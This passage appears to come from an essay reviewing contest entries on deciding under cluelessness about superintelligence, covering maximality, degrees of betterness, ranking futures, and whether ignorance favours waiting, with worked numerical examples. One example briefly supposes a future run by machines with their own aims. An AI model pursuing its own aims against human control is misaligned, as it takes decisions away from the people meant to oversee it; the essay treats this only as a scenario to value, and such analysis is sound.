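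Thornley recommends avoiding any action that isn't best on at least one reasonable credence, and choosing an action that is uniquely best on at least one. Jesse Clifton, a judge, called the argument neat but thought this was very weak support for an action. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one reasonable credence but terrible on another, on which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause.

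Magnus Vinding shared second prize for an attack on maximality itself. Suppose an action might prevent an enormous amount of torture and at worst would add a nanosecond of it. Under maximality, that nanosecond is enough to make the action incomparable with doing nothing. Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, suggests that an option can instead be better to some degree. If its expected value, compared with doing nothing, could be anything from a loss of *L* to a gain of *G*, one simple measure is

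degree of betterness = (*G* − *L*) / (*G* + *L*),

which runs from −1 to 1.

We can apply this to the catch-all. If *c* is 0.15, superintelligence could be worse than the baseline by 0.375 or better by 2.625, so it is better to degree 0.75. If *c* is 0.5, the possible loss is 4.75 and the possible gain is 5.25, so the degree is 0.05. This seems more accurate than saying we have a full verdict when *c* is 0.119 and none when it is 0.121.

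The measure depends on the two ends of the range, though, and we know least about those. If the catch-all's average value could be as low as −20 instead of −10, the degree at *c* = 0.5 would fall from 0.05 to −0.3. DiGiovanni says he sees no reason to think the upper end of such a range is either farther from or nearer to zero than the lower end. Clifton adds that background events common to two options can reverse their ranking on the measure without changing the difference between them. Vinding doesn't insist on this formula, and his objection to the sudden jump holds without it.

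### Choosing an action and judging a future

DiGiovanni's argument is about actions, and we can sometimes rank futures when we can't rank the actions that might lead to them. In one of his examples, a future run by benevolent people is worth 70 to 75, one run by machines with their own aims is worth 40 to 65, and one run by malevolent people is worth 0 to 30. The ranking is clear. Now suppose a safety project moves 10 percentage points of probability from the machines to the benevolent people, but also moves 1 point from the machines to the malevolent people. If the benevolent future is worth 70, the machines' future 65 and the malevolent one 0, the project changes the expected value by

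0.10 × (70 − 65) + 0.01 × (0 − 65) = −0.15.

With the most favourable values, the change is +3.4. We therefore can't say whether the project should be funded, though we can still judge between the three futures.

The foreseeable differences between futures may also be larger. A donation does a small amount of foreseeable good, which its unforeseen effects can easily outweigh. Whether humanity survives makes a much bigger difference, so we would have to be unaware of much more before we doubted which outcome was better.

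In other ways, judging a future is harder than choosing an action. Bracketing gives us a reason to act while leaving some effects out, but a net judgment has to include them. Tossing a coin may be a good way to choose between two plans, but it can't make one future better than another. Soares and others point out that we have to choose something even if we are clueless, but nobody has to judge the future, so their point gives us no reason to think there is a verdict. Vinding's degrees of betterness are more useful, since a future can be better to some degree whether or not anyone can choose it.

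*A case for ignoring unawareness* (Crisford, 2026) discusses another pragmatic response, which is to assume that the argument is wrong because we would otherwise have no reason to choose anything. That might make sense for someone who has to act, but it doesn't help us judge a future, because needing a verdict doesn't make it true.

The number of possibilities we could be missing depends on the scope of the question. DiGiovanni counts every being in the universe, and on that scale even human extinction is hard to judge. Another civilization might settle the space we would have settled, and we have little idea whether it would use it better. Someone who asks only about people on Earth over the next century has fewer possibilities to miss and may be able to reach a verdict, as long as she does not claim that it covers everything.

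### Whether ignorance is a reason to wait

If we can't tell whether a permanent step would be good, it seems wise to prefer one we can reverse. Suppose the catch-all has a probability of 50%, and its average value is either +10 or −10. Launching a superintelligence is then worth 6.25 or −3.75, while never launching is worth 1. Launching is better if the probability that the average is +10 exceeds 47.5%. Someone whose credence in +10 ranges from 10% to 85% therefore can't rank the two options.

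Suppose that waiting ten years would reveal which case is real but reduce the value of either outcome by 0.5. We would then launch only in the good case, so waiting is worth 5.75 in the good case and 0.5 in the bad one. Waiting is better than launching now if the probability of the good case is below about 89%, and better than never launching if it is above about 9.5%. Waiting therefore beats both alternatives across her entire range, though only narrowly at the low end. So not knowing which case is real can be a reason to wait, even when it is not a reason to launch now or to rule out launching forever.

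*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* makes the general point that a policy of learning first and choosing later leaves us free to do what we would have done anyway, as long as the learning doesn't remove any options or have large consequences of its own.

If superintelligence is delayed, people who die in the meantime lose any chance of the longer lives it might have given them, and a less careful developer might launch first. DiGiovanni doubts that even less drastic ways of leaving decisions to the future, such as saving money or doing research, are clearly better than the alternatives. Money saved for later can't pay for something urgent now, and research can lead people to a worse plan as well as a better one.

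Waiting is also worthwhile only if we are likely enough to learn something from it. If there were only a 10% chance of learning which case was real, and we would launch anyway if we learned nothing, the delay would prevent an average loss of 0.475 in the bad case. This is less than the 0.5 lost by waiting, so launching at once would be better in both cases. Some surprises may only appear once a superintelligence exists, just as some of a medicine's side effects only appear once people take it. Small trials could reveal these surprises, as long as the trials stayed small.

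The length of a delay affects which dangers people can find. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger AI model helps to build the next one. A wait that short has few drawbacks and leaves most options open. Testers would have time to look for faults they already know about, but they probably would not find dangers nobody has thought of, because they would not know what to test. A delay of several years would give people more chance to think of those dangers, but it would also let less careful developers catch up.
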